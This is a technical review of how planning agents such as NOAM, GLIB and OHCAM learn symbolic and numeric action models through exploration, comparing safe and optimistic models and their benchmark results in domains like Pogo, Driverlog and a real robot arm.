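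This test rules out far less area than the planes do. With the truck's doors closed, its three numeric failures prove that driving is impossible in only about 1.4 of the 100 units of area, whereas the planes exclude 64. The 1.4 units form three thin wedges, one behind each failure as seen from the successes. The safe model permits another 4 units, so the outcome is unsettled in the remaining 95 or so.

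NOAM ignores the planes when it decides whether a trial is informative, so it may try to drive with 3.5 units of fuel even though the optimistic model forbids it. Such a trial can reveal that a plane is in the wrong place.

However, failures with an unknown cause don't count in the second and third conditions. If the agent fails in a state that breaks both halves of the safe model, the published definition can therefore still classify the same attempt in that state as informative, even though it is certain to fail again. Before an action's first success, this can apply to every failure. A program could prevent such repeats by remembering the relevant facts and quantities of each unexplained failure.

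NOAM also doesn't rank the informative actions. It treats an attempt in which ten candidate preconditions are false the same as one in which a single candidate is false. The attempt with ten is more likely to fail, and its failure narrows down the cause much less. For a physical machine, it would be sensible to prefer the attempt with one.

### Choosing among nearby actions or planning towards a distant one

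NOAM chooses among the actions it can try in its current state, whereas OLAM can plan a route to a state where a useful trial is possible. Suppose a robot arm has learned how to use the light switch but not whether grasping needs the light. OLAM can plan to turn off the light and then try to grasp. For NOAM, turning off the light is uninformative because the safe model already permits it, so NOAM tries an informative action instead if there is one. It chooses an action at random only when none is informative, and it might then turn off the light.

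NOAM could therefore spend many steps moving through familiar states while a useful experiment is two steps away. It may also try several risky actions in the same state, because a failed action is assumed to leave the state unchanged.

But choosing locally is simpler, especially with numbers. The goal that Lamanna and colleagues give OLAM's planner lists every combination of false candidates worth testing. With continuous quantities there are infinitely many states to test, so they can't be listed without grouping them into regions. The unsettled region for the truck is a square with a rectangular hole and three wedges missing. NOAM only has to check whether its present state lies in this region. It repeats this check for each way of filling an action's blanks, and the largest problem in its tests, from the Driverlog domain, had 89,144 of these.

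OLAM's approach also requires a model good enough to plan a route. At the start, the safe model permits almost nothing, so the agent can plan routes to few states. NOAM's local choice works from the first step, and its optimistic plans can later take the agent to more distant states. These plans aim at the goal of the current problem, so they produce useful trials only incidentally.

### Why the optimistic model is not complete

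NOAM's optimistic model, unlike a complete model, can rule out steps that would work, so finding no plan with it doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable.

The optimistic model can reject valid steps, partly because of its planes. If the truck has 3.5 units of fuel and needs to make one delivery, the model from the worked example gives no plan, although the truck could drive. In the Farmland domain, the optimistic model rejected about 17% of the valid steps in the test data even after 80 training episodes.

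Incorrectly learned effects can also make the planner miss solutions. If the model predicts that crafting always sets the number of sticks to four, the planner can't find a way to get eight, although crafting twice would produce them. Aineto and Scala's complete model avoids this by including every outcome consistent with the evidence, while SVRAM predicts only one.

When NOAM finds no plan, it explores rather than concluding that the problem is unsolvable. If the agent happens to try the truck with 3.5 units of fuel, the success corrects the plane. But NOAM doesn't search for states that its planes wrongly exclude, so the mistake can last for many episodes. It may also go unnoticed when another plan solves the problem.

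For the yes-or-no preconditions, the clauses are as permissive as those of a complete model. The numeric preconditions are harder. In the truck example, a complete numeric model would have to permit everything outside the three thin wedges, which is about 98.6 of the 100 units of area, compared with 36 for the planes. Most of that area would lead to failed plans. A single list of inequalities that must all hold also can't describe the region, because it has notches in its sides.

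Aineto and Scala's numeric method keeps the guarantee, but the user has to specify the kinds of inequality. For the earlier truck, which drove with 40 litres of fuel and failed with 10, their method sets the optimistic limit at 10 litres, while SVRAM would set it at 25, halfway between. SVRAM doesn't need the form of the inequality in advance, but if the true limit is 15 litres, it will report no plan for a truck with 20.

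## How much coverage optimism added in NOAM's tests, and how many plans failed

Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM's two finished models on problems it had not learned from, in nine simulated domains with numeric rules. Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and an extended version of Counters come from the International Planning Competition. Farmland and Sailing come from earlier work on numeric planning, and Sword and Pogo are crafting tasks in Minecraft.

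Each domain had 100 problems. NOAM learned from 80 of them, with one episode per problem. Two existing planners, ENHSP and Metric-FF, then tried to solve the other 20 with each model separately. Mordoch and colleagues repeated this five times, holding back a different 20 each time, so each problem served as a test once and one percentage point in the table stands for one problem. They included only problems that at least one of the planners could solve with the true model, so a report of "no plan" was always wrong.

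| Domain | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan | Safe: timed out | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: timed out | Optimistic: plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 5 |
| Pogo | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
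| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Sword | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 71 | 10 | 19 | 80 | 7 | 12 |

The table leaves out refused actions in safe plans and reports of "no plan" under the optimistic model, neither of which occurred. The Farmland figures add up to 96 for each model because rounding errors left a numeric goal unmet in the other four problems.

On average, the optimistic model solved nine more problems per hundred than the safe model, but few domains were close to that average. It solved 47 more in both Driverlog and Satellite, 38 more in Rovers and 23 more in Depots. It solved three to eight fewer in each of Farmland, Sailing and Sword, and 57 fewer in Pogo. Without Pogo, the optimistic model solved 87% of problems on average and the safe model 70%, and only 4% of the optimistic model's plans failed.

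### What the two models would solve together

NOAM plans with the safe model first and uses the optimistic one only if the safe model gives no plan. Mordoch and colleagues don't report test scores for this combination, but limits on its scores follow from their results. It solves every problem that either model solves, so in each domain it solves at least as many as the better of the two, for an average of at least 88%. An optimistic plan can fail only on a problem for which the safe model gave no plan, which limits failed plans to about 5% of problems, compared with 12% for the optimistic model alone.

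The optimistic model helps most in Depots, Driverlog, Rovers and Satellite, where it adds at least 155 solved problems out of 400 and causes at most three failed plans. In the other five domains, it may add no solved problems and could cause up to 44 failed plans in 500 problems, 36 of them in Pogo and Sailing.

These limits also show how harmful a failed plan can be before optimism is no longer worthwhile. Used alone, the optimistic model solves 83 more problems than the safe model over all nine domains but produces 111 failed plans, so it is worth using only if a failed plan does less than about three quarters as much harm as a solved problem does good. If the agent tries the safe model first, it solves at least 155 more problems than with the safe model alone, with at most 47 failed plans. Optimism would then be worthwhile even if a failed plan did three times as much harm as a solved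 problem does good. This calculation covers only the finished models and excludes the failures that NOAM needed to learn them.

### Why the safe model ran out of time

With the safe model, the planners ran out of time on 170 of the 900 test problems and reported no plan on 88. Nearly all the time-outs were in Depots, Driverlog, Sailing and Satellite. More than half of the "no plan" reports came from Rovers. That domain has 26 kinds of yes-or-no fact, far more than any other, so there are many accidental preconditions to remove.

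A time-out can mean that a plan exists under the model but the planner was too slow to find it, or that no plan exists and the planner was too slow to establish this. Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning*, point out that numeric planning is undecidable in general, so no program can always tell whether a plan exists. Some of the 170 time-outs therefore probably occurred on problems that have no plan under the safe model.

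In Driverlog, however, slow search seems to have limited the safe model during training. The share of problems that NOAM solved with this model rose at first and then began to fall. New successes only make a safe model more permissive, so it still allows every plan it allowed before. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the planner timed out because the safe model had grown more complex. Each new success can add a corner to the convex hull, which gives the planner more inequalities to check at every step.

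The number of time-outs also depends on the planner. *RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that plans with a safe numeric model and lets a reinforcement learning program act when the planner finds no plan. Its only planner, Metric-FF, had a 60-second limit and ran out of time in about 110 of 300 training episodes on small Pogo maps and about 282 on large ones. NOAM's two planners timed out on only two of 100 Pogo problems. The two studies describe the Pogo task differently, so the planners may not explain the whole gap.

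A planner needs only one route to the goal, so the share of valid steps that a model permits is a poor predictor of how many problems it solves. The safe model permitted only 22% of the valid steps in the Sword test data but solved 96% of the problems. In Rovers it permitted 68% of the valid steps and solved 50% of the problems. RAMP's safe model permitted about 13% of valid steps in small Depot problems, yet its planner solved about 996 of 1,000 training episodes.

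### Accurate rules and failing plans in Pogo

In Pogo, the agent has to craft a pogo stick. It collects logs from trees, makes planks from the logs and sticks from the planks, and then builds a tree tap to get a sack of polyisoprene, the rubber for the pogo stick. Finally, it crafts the pogo stick from four sticks, two planks and the sack.

The optimistic model's preconditions for these actions had a precision of 1.00, so at least 99.5% of the test steps it permitted worked. Yet 76% of its plans included a step that the environment rejected. Random errors in so few steps can't explain this. Solutions on the smallest Pogo maps mostly took five to 12 steps in the 2025 study by Benyamin and colleagues. If one step in 200 failed at random, about 6% of 12-step plans would fail. For 76% to fail, about 11% of steps would have to fail in 12-step plans, or about 25% in five-step plans.

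The precision score covers different steps from the plans. Mordoch and colleagues measured precision on plans made with the true model and on 500 random actions per test problem, 40% of them impossible. Pogo has 1,442 grounded actions, which matches Benyamin and colleagues' count for a map of six by six cells. Of these, 1,296 are teleports from one specific cell to another, and all but two of the rest also require the agent to be in a specific cell. In any state, about 1,400 actions are impossible because the agent is somewhere else, and only five can fail for lack of materials. If the impossible test actions were a fair sample, only about one in 280 tested whether the model had learned how many planks or sticks a recipe needs. The score therefore mostly measures whether the model has learned that an agent can't act from a cell it isn't in.

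A planner chooses actions that lead to the goal, and every Pogo plan ends with crafting the pogo stick. Suppose the agent has crafted it with four or more sticks and failed with zero. NOAM's optimistic learner sets the minimum halfway between, at two. One batch of crafting gives four sticks and the tree tap uses one, which leaves three. The real recipe needs more than three, but three are enough under the learned rule, so the planner skips the second batch and the last step fails. One wrong limit can therefore make nearly every plan fail, even though almost none of the random test actions would reveal it.

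This example is hypothetical, because Mordoch and colleagues don't report which steps failed. Other results suggest that the preconditions caused the failures. In Pogo, the learned numeric effects had no measured error, and the safe model, which learns its numeric effects in the same way and used the same planners, produced no failing plans. Sailing shows a similar pattern, with a precision of 1.00 but 17% of plans failing. Its rescue action requires four inequalities to hold, while its other actions have no numeric conditions. Counters had the lowest precision, 0.97, but only 3% of its plans failed. Recording the precision of the steps the planner chooses would test the explanation directly.

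*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* reports prediction accuracy separately from problem solving, because a model can make false predictions and still solve problems. In Pogo, the optimistic model made accurate predictions but failed at problem solving.

### Planners that exploit errors in a model

Researchers who train neural networks to predict how an environment behaves call this problem model exploitation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes it for simulated physical systems. The reward predicted during planning was higher than the reward obtained, and in one case the planner found a sequence of actions that the learned model wrongly predicted would avoid a collision. That error appeared only during planning, because finding the sequence required a search. The average prediction error also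 did not show which of two trained models would be better for planning. Combining several models, a common remedy, was not enough to prevent exploitation.

The damage there was small, with rewards for most systems only slightly below what the planner obtained with the true model. An agent of this kind replans as it acts, so it can correct a bad prediction at the next step. In NOAM's tests, the planner produced one plan, which failed if any step was refused. An agent that replanned after the refusal might have solved many of the Pogo problems, if it had not already used up the materials.

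*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines two models of the same environment as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. For example, suppose the reward for finishing a pogo stick shrinks by 10% with every step. Under the learned rule, an eight-step plan that skips the second batch of sticks is worth 0.43, and the correct nine-step plan is worth 0.39. In reality, the shorter plan is worth nothing.

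By this definition, a safe model can also be exploitable. If it forbids a short plan that would work, it ranks a longer plan above the short one. The agent then takes more steps than it needs to, but its plan doesn't fail.

The paper proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. Among policies that may change over time, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally. For a small set of policies, the usual conditions don't guarantee that the agent can avoid exploitation. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping the harm from exploitation below a chosen level. These results concern rewards in finite environments, so they apply to NOAM only by analogy, but they suggest that better average accuracy alone would not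 solve the Pogo problem.

Failed plans can help an agent find such errors. *GLIB* (2020), which describes an agent that explores by setting itself goals, treats a failed plan as the ideal case because it gives the agent useful data. It considers the real problem to be a search that finds no plan when one exists.

Once the safe model could solve most of the problems in Pogo, NOAM rarely executed optimistic plans and so rarely learned where they failed. This may be partly why its optimistic model stayed wrong there. A variant of NOAM without the safe model solved 58% of the Pogo training problems, while the optimistic model from the full system solved 24% of the test problems. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 58% probably includes goals that the agent reached while exploring.

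### What each part of NOAM contributed

Mordoch and colleagues also ran NOAM with parts removed. The table gives the percentage of training problems that each variant solved, averaged over all 80 episodes, including the early ones, when the agent knew almost nothing. "Informative" means that the agent preferred trials with an unsettled outcome when it explored.

| Domain | Safe model, random exploration | Optimistic model, random | Optimistic model, informative | Both models, random | Both models, informative (NOAM) |
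|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 16 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| Depots | 59 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Driverlog | 50 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Farmland | 92 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Pogo | 3 | 6 | 58 | 24 | 75 |
| Rovers | 43 | 63 | 66 | 67 | 56 |
| Sailing | 0 | 15 | 34 | 30 | 67 |
| Satellite | 3 | 43 | 44 | 28 | 40 |
| Sword | 78 | 91 | 98 | 89 | 99 |
| Average | 38 | 66 | 75 | 69 | 80 |

Adding the optimistic model to the safe model made the largest difference, raising average coverage from 38% to 69% with random exploration in both cases. Informative exploration raised it to 80%, but almost all of this gain came from Pogo and Sailing, where a random walk rarely meets the conditions of the action that completes the task. In Counters, Depots, Driverlog and Farmland, informative exploration changed coverage by at most one percentage point.

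The results in the Satellite domain are the clearest evidence that safe plans can slow learning because they yield no information. With random exploration, the optimistic model alone solved 43% of the problems, and trying the safe model first reduced this to 28%. NOAM's informative exploration recovered most of the loss.

In Rovers, the figure rose from 63% to 67% in the same comparison, so the safe model did no harm. Mordoch and colleagues say a random walk explored the environment better there than informative trials did. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

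### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Mordoch and colleagues also compared NOAM with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. PPO needs inputs of a fixed size, so they could compare the two only on Sword and Pogo, where all problems have the same number of objects. They tuned PPO's settings on ten extra maps and gave it the same training limits as NOAM. PPO solved 61% of the test problems in Sword and 1% in Pogo, while NOAM's safe model solved 96% and 81%.

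The comparison shows that NOAM learns more than PPO from little experience, but not which method is better in the long run. PPO is designed for a wider range of environments, including random and partly hidden ones, and doesn't assume that rules have a simple form. It does much better with more training. In the 2025 study by Benyamin and colleagues, PPO had 6,000 steps on each of 50 small Pogo maps and solved 92% of them on average, but it had several attempts at each map and was tested on the same maps it trained on.

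More data would probably help the safe model too. In the same study, a safe learner trained on 800 expert plans solved 95% to 100% of small Pogo problems, depending on solution length. NOAM's 81% after 80 episodes therefore seems to reflect a lack of data more than a limit of safe models.

### Failed trials and missing baselines

Mordoch and colleagues don't report how many trials failed during learning, but the number could be large. Pogo has 1,442 grounded actions, of which at most 42 are possible in any state. An agent that chose at random from all 1,442 would fail on average at least 33 times for every success, or more than 3,000 times in an exploration phase with 100 successful steps. NOAM avoids many of these failures once it has learned that it must stand in the right cell.

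The scores also don't penalize failures, so a variant that solved a problem after thousands of refused actions gets the same credit as one that solved it with its first plan. For a robot, the full system's advantage over a variant could disappear if the full system failed many more times.

RAMP, which four of NOAM's five creators had already described in 2025, also learns numeric action models online. Mordoch and colleagues nonetheless treat NOAM as the first system to do so and, for lack of a natural baseline, compare it mainly with its own parts. Benyamin and colleagues tested RAMP on versions of Counters, Depots, Sailing and Pogo in 2026, but they report success on repeated training problems, so the figures can't be compared with NOAM's. RAMP has no optimistic model and relies on PPO to explore. Running both systems on the same problems and counting refused actions would show whether planning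 with a risky model solves more problems per failure than exploring with PPO does.

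## Other ways to choose the next trial: optimistic plans, invented goals and competing hypotheses

NOAM picks at random among the informative actions in its current state, and OLAM heads for the first informative state its planner finds. Other agents use what they have learned to choose trials more selectively. They may follow an optimistic plan towards the goal, set themselves goals they have never reached, or look for the action whose outcome is most uncertain.

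### Planning to the goal with an optimistic model

An agent that earns a reward only for reaching its goal gets no useful feedback until it first reaches the goal. In *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*, Sreedharan and Katz (2023) give such an agent an optimistic action model and a planner. The agent plans a route to the goal, tries it, corrects the model where it was wrong, and repeats this until a plan works. It returns to its starting state after each attempt. A person supplies the possible facts, the objects and the goal, and the theory assumes that the agent can tell without error which facts hold.

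In the initial model, actions have no preconditions, and every action makes all facts true and none false. Any single action therefore seems to achieve any goal. After a successful trial, the agent removes every fact that was false afterwards from the action's additions and records any fact that the action deleted. It updates the preconditions by nearly the same rules as the permissive lists in Aineto and Scala's complete model, so a failure can leave several alternative precondition lists.

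Suppose there are five facts: the gripper is empty, the lamp is on, the cup is clear, the gripper holds the cup, and the cup is in the box. The goal is to have the cup in the box, and a book is lying on the cup. The first plan might be to switch on the lamp, which under the initial model also puts the cup in the box. The lamp comes on but the cup doesn't move, so the agent removes that effect from the model. It then tries to grasp the cup and fails. The new rule permits a grasp if at least one of the three facts that were false at the time is true, meaning the cup is clear, the gripper holds it, or it is in the box. If a grasp succeeds once the book is out of the way, only "the cup is clear" remains in the rule, because the other two facts were false before that success.

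The published rule for failures adds more alternatives than necessary. If the arm later fails to grasp the cup because it is holding a spoon, the agent extends "the cup is clear" with each fact that was false, including "the gripper holds the cup" and "the cup is in the box", even though the earlier success had already excluded both. Aineto and Scala's method would leave them out because it also keeps the strict list P. Without P, the agent may waste trials on these alternatives before another success removes them.

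A complete model needs a separate outcome for every combination of unsettled effects. Here one version of each action is enough, which adds everything the action might add and deletes only what the agent has seen it delete. This works because goals and preconditions in this setting only require facts to be true, so extra true facts can't block a plan. The model isn't strictly complete, since it predicts states with too many true facts, but any sequence of actions that would reach the goal in reality is also a plan in the model. Sreedharan and Katz prove that the agent stops after a finite number of steps. They also prove that it finds a route to the goal if one exists and the planner always finds a plan when the model contains one. Unlike Mehta and colleagues, they don't limit the number of failed plans.

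### Ten plans at a time

Sreedharan and Katz's agent uses a diverse planner, which returns several plans with different actions. The agent asks for ten plans and tries them in turn until one works, updating the model after each failure. If all ten fail, it plans again. The published algorithm doesn't check whether an early failure rules out a later plan in the same batch, so the agent may execute plans it could have rejected. The agent also removes an action from planning after ten failures in a row, but raises this limit if the planner then finds no plan.

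With a little human help, the agent can share what it learns between similar actions. A person marks picking up the red block and picking up the green block as versions of one action, and lists the objects involved in a consistent order. If picking up the red block turns out not to switch on the lamp, the agent removes that effect for the green block too.

Sreedharan and Katz compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes acts at random. Each method had 10 minutes per problem, or 30 minutes in the grid-world domain Minigrid.

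| Domain | Problems | Solved by Q-learning | Solved by optimistic planning | Solved with sharing between similar actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Elevator | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gripper | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Minigrid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 7 | 16 |

R-MAX also took part, as did a hierarchical reinforcement learning method that ran only on Minigrid. Neither reached a goal.

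Sharing between similar actions made the largest difference. On the first Blocks problem, the agent took 592 steps on average with sharing and 19,262 without it, while Q-learning took 9,164. So optimistic planning without sharing was sometimes worse than Q-learning, which explores in a mostly undirected way. Even with sharing, the agent needed up to 624,490 steps on a Gripper problem with about 36 possible facts. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot that takes ten seconds per action would need more than two months.

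In the same work, Sreedharan and Katz compared their agent with a cautious learner. They gave this safe learning algorithm up to 600,000 steps from random walks in the Blocks problems, about three times as many as their agent needed on the hardest one. The safe model produced a plan for only one of the five problems, after about 548,000 steps on average, while their agent solved that problem in 592 steps.

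The gap exaggerates the disadvantage of caution, though. Juba and colleagues' safe learner recovered the exact rules of most benchmark domains from a single recorded plan. The poor result here is probably due to the random walks, which rarely produce useful successes. A safe learner therefore needs an outside source of good recordings, whereas an optimistic planner can look for its own evidence.

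Sreedharan and Katz also tried carrying rules over from a small Minigrid map to larger ones. This cut the average number of steps from about 368,000 to 143,000 on an eight-by-eight map, but raised it from about 21,500 to 27,700 on a six-by-six map. With the original rule for dropping actions, starting from learned rules hurt performance because the agent tested useful actions early, saw them fail and stopped considering them. These comparisons therefore used a rule that brings dropped actions back more often.

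### Goals the agent has never reached

An agent with no task can invent its own goals. In *GLIB*, short for goal-literal babbling, the agent picks as its goal a small set of literals it has never seen true together, and picks an action to try when it gets there. It uses its current rules to plan a way to the goal, follows the plan and then takes the chosen action. If the planner finds no plan after 100 such choices, the agent takes a random action.

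What counts as a novel goal depends on the mode. In grounded mode, the goal names particular objects, such as "the cup is on the box". In lifted mode, it leaves the objects unspecified, such as "something is on something else". Once the agent has seen a spoon on a plate, the lifted goal is no longer novel, but the grounded goal about the cup and the box still is. Lifted goals push the agent towards new kinds of situation, but the agent runs out of them in a domain with few kinds of fact. Grounded goals last longer but may lead to many near-repetitions. The agent discards goals that its current rules treat as impossible or unchangeable.

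A separate learner produces the rules. The main learner used in the experiments searches for a small set of rules, each with an action, its preconditions and a probability for each possible outcome. One outcome can be "noise", which covers anything the rule doesn't explain. The program relearns the rules only when an observation differs from the most likely prediction.

The resulting model is a best guess, so it is neither safe nor complete. In GLIB's example of a robot in a building with locked rooms, the initial model predicts that no action has any effect, so the planner finds no plans and the robot moves at random. After one successful move, the learner overgeneralizes to a rule that the robot can move anywhere. The robot then sets a goal in a locked room, the plan fails, and the learner adds the missing condition to the rule. The overly permissive rule is useful because it leads the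 robot to try the move that reveals the error.

A best guess can also be too strict, so the agent may find no plan to a place it could reach. The random actions are meant to help it escape this. The model learned by GLIB converges to the true one with probability 1 under three conditions: random behaviour would keep revisiting every reachable state, the rule learner converges given enough data, and every plan the planner returns has some minimum chance of success under the learned model.

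This guarantee implies little about speed, because the proof derives convergence from random behaviour. Each invented goal either comes true, so it stops being novel, or comes to look unreachable under the learned rules. Since there are finitely many goals, the agent eventually runs out of them and acts at random from then on.

GLIB's speed was tested in six domains, with ten runs of each method. It did better than random actions and four earlier exploration methods in all six. The lifted mode was best in five, and the grounded mode was best in Triangle Tireworld, which has few kinds of fact. In Keys and Doors, the building with locked rooms, GLIB needed up to a hundred times fewer steps than its competitors. The robot must fetch the right key before it can enter a room there, which invented goals often require but a random walk rarely achieves.

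GLIB also performed best with a second rule learner, which suggests that the gain came from the choice of trials. Small improvements in prediction accuracy often produced large gains in problem solving.

Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* that GLIB's advantage shrinks in larger domains. Their test domain, Baking-Large, has up to 2,523 grounded actions and about 1,600 possible facts, and baking two soufflés takes more than 26 steps. An agent that chooses goals and actions at random rarely meets the conditions for a useful trial there. Even a helper program that knew the true rules did badly when it looked only two steps ahead for an action whose outcome the learned rules predicted wrongly, because it usually found none and fell back on random actions.

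Feng and colleagues fixed this with two kinds of help. They gave the agent one demonstration of each distinct effect its tasks required, and they used the true rules to send it to states where a trial would correct a precondition. Demonstrations alone were enough to learn the Gripper domain, from just three steps, but Baking-Large also needed the guidance. The method favors states where many surplus conditions are false at once, which is sensible when the true rules are known, since a success with five surplus conditions false removes all five. An agent without those rules would risk a failure it couldn't interpret. Feng and colleagues present their method as a target for future systems, because it requires the rules that the agent is meant to learn.

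### Adding conditions only when simpler rules fail

OHCAM, the system in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, keeps many competing rules and a probability for each. It can also learn conditional and quantified effects, which the agents above don't learn directly. An example of a conditional effect is that wiping a plate leaves water on it only if the sponge is wet. A quantified effect changes objects that the action doesn't name, as when wiping the plate knocks a can off it.

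For each possible effect, OHCAM starts with three hypotheses: the action never causes it, always makes the fact true, or always makes it false. More complicated hypotheses add conditions one at a time. The weight of a hypothesis is

weight = α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions)

where α and ε are between 0 and 1. The robot experiments set both to 0.1, so each condition and each wrong prediction makes a hypothesis ten times less likely. Suppose the robot has wiped a plate ten times with the lamp on, four times with a wet sponge, and found water only after those four.

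| Hypothesis | Conditions | Wrong predictions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| wiping never leaves water | 0 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| wiping always leaves water | 0 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| it leaves water if the sponge is wet | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| it leaves water if the sponge is wet and the lamp is on | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |

OHCAM can find the best combination of conditions without listing them all. Adding a condition to a rule can remove false predictions of water, but can't add new predictions of water. An extension of "always" could therefore at best have one condition and no errors, for a weight of 0.1. This is better than any of the initial hypotheses, so OHCAM tries adding conditions. Once it has found the rule about the wet sponge, any rule with more conditions can have a weight of at most 0.01, and a search for the single best rule can stop. During exploration, OHCAM searches further and keeps the 128 best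 hypotheses, because it needs several plausible rules to compare.

The same weights let OHCAM tolerate errors. If the camera misses the water after one of the wet wipes, a version space would discard the correct rule. OHCAM only lowers the rule's weight to 0.01, which is still ten times the weight of "never", which has now been wrong three times. Adding an accidental condition that explains the mistake would also give a weight of at most 0.01, so a second condition has to remove at least two errors to improve the score. In the simulations without noise, ε is so small that one wrong prediction practically eliminates a hypothesis.

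When an action changes an object it doesn't name, OHCAM looks for the simplest chain of relations connecting that object to the ones the action does name. The can was on the plate, so the first explanation is that wiping a plate affects whatever is on it. The method assumes that such a chain exists and that each effect has only one explanation.

Unlike Stern and Juba's rule, OHCAM begins with no conditions and adds them when predictions fail. Its rules are therefore likely to be too permissive at first, and plans made with them may not work.

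### Trying the action on which the hypotheses disagree

To choose a trial, OHCAM lets its hypotheses vote on the outcome, each with its own probability, and measures how divided the vote is. The measure is entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if all hypotheses agree and 1 if they are evenly split. For an action that works with probability p, the score is

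score = H(p) + p × (sum of the entropies of the individual effects)

The second part is multiplied by p because the agent sees the effects only if the action works. A trial scores 0 if it is certain to fail or its outcome is otherwise certain.

The earlier example, with ten candidate literals of which three are real preconditions, shows which trials this score favours. The table gives the score when the effects are known, and when one effect still has a 50% chance of being real and any successful trial would settle it. The probabilities assume that every set of three preconditions is equally likely, whereas OHCAM would give simpler rules more weight.

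| Candidates false in the trial | Chance that the action works | Score, effects known | Score, one effect unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.87 | 1.16 |

If the effects are known, the best trial makes two candidates false and fails 53% of the time, compared with 30% for testing one candidate. If an effect is unsettled, testing one candidate is best. OHCAM therefore chooses a trial that is less likely to fail when it can learn the effect only from a success, but the score doesn't penalize failure.

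An informative state may be several actions away, so OHCAM simulates sequences of four actions. For each sequence, it draws a model at random according to the probabilities and simulates actions that are possible under that model. It repeats this up to 1,000 times or for five seconds. It then adds up the scores along each sequence, giving less weight to steps it is unlikely to reach, carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts again. Four steps are enough to move two objects, but in a domain like Baking-Large the useful trials may be much further away.

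OHCAM extends an older idea used in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017), where the agent also kept a distribution over symbolic models and chose the actions expected to reduce its uncertainty most. That agent formed its own facts by grouping sensor readings, and it outperformed random and greedy exploration in two computer games. In *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Stochastic Settings*, Karia et al. (2023) explored the space of possible models in environments whose rules can change between tasks.

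A person still has to supply OHCAM's list of facts, which is a weak point. If no fact records whether the sponge is wet, no hypothesis can mention it. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system for the interactive puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, therefore lets the agent revise how it describes the world as well as its rules.

### OHCAM in simulation and on a robot arm

In six simulated domains, OHCAM learned from 100 actions and was scored on the share of ten harder problems that its plans solved. The strongest competitor on average was Conditional-SAM, a safe learner that handles conditional effects. Conditional-SAM learned from 100 recorded actions, mostly from expert plans.

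| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

In Nurikabe, a tile puzzle, the safe learner's rules predicted every test step correctly, but planning with them solved no problems. Conditional-SAM often learned preconditions so complicated that the planner ran out of time, as it did with NOAM's safe model. OHCAM's weakest domain was CityCar, where one effect occurs only if the agent destroys a road while a car is on it.

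The experiments also separate the choice of trials from the learning method, which the comparison between OLAM and FAMA didn't do. The other learners solved more problems when they learned from OHCAM's trials than from random ones, so at least part of OHCAM's advantage comes from trying better actions.

Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian built OHCAM and tested it on a real robot arm with two kinds of task, stacking blocks and cleaning a plate. Some of the blocks were magnetic, so lifting one could lift another. The robot made 250 trials for each kind of task, which took 45 to 75 minutes. About 5% of the trials went wrong, mostly because of perception errors. OHCAM's plans then solved all ten block tasks and all five cleaning tasks, while a hand-written model without conditional effects solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the cleaning tasks.

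### How the three designs handle risk

| | Sreedharan and Katz | *GLIB* | OHCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimistic | the model, which allows every plan that might work | the goals, which the agent has never reached; the rules are a best guess | the preference for rules with few conditions |
| What leads to a trial | a plan for the task | a plan for a novel goal, or a random action if there is none | the sequence of actions with the most disagreement |
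| Does a safe model limit the actions? | no | no | no |
| Are failures counted? | only to drop actions that keep failing; results give total steps | no; results give total steps | each uses up one action of the budget; no separate total |

All three agents accept failures in order to learn faster, and none limits how many it makes. Sreedharan and Katz explicitly assume that the agent has a simulator or that its mistakes do no irreversible damage, and they regard pessimism as a burden in that setting. GLIB relies on a fresh start after at most 25 steps. This matters in Exploding Blocks, one of its test domains, where any contact with a block may destroy it for the rest of the episode. The learner gets new blocks in the next episode, and the results don't include how many it destroyed.

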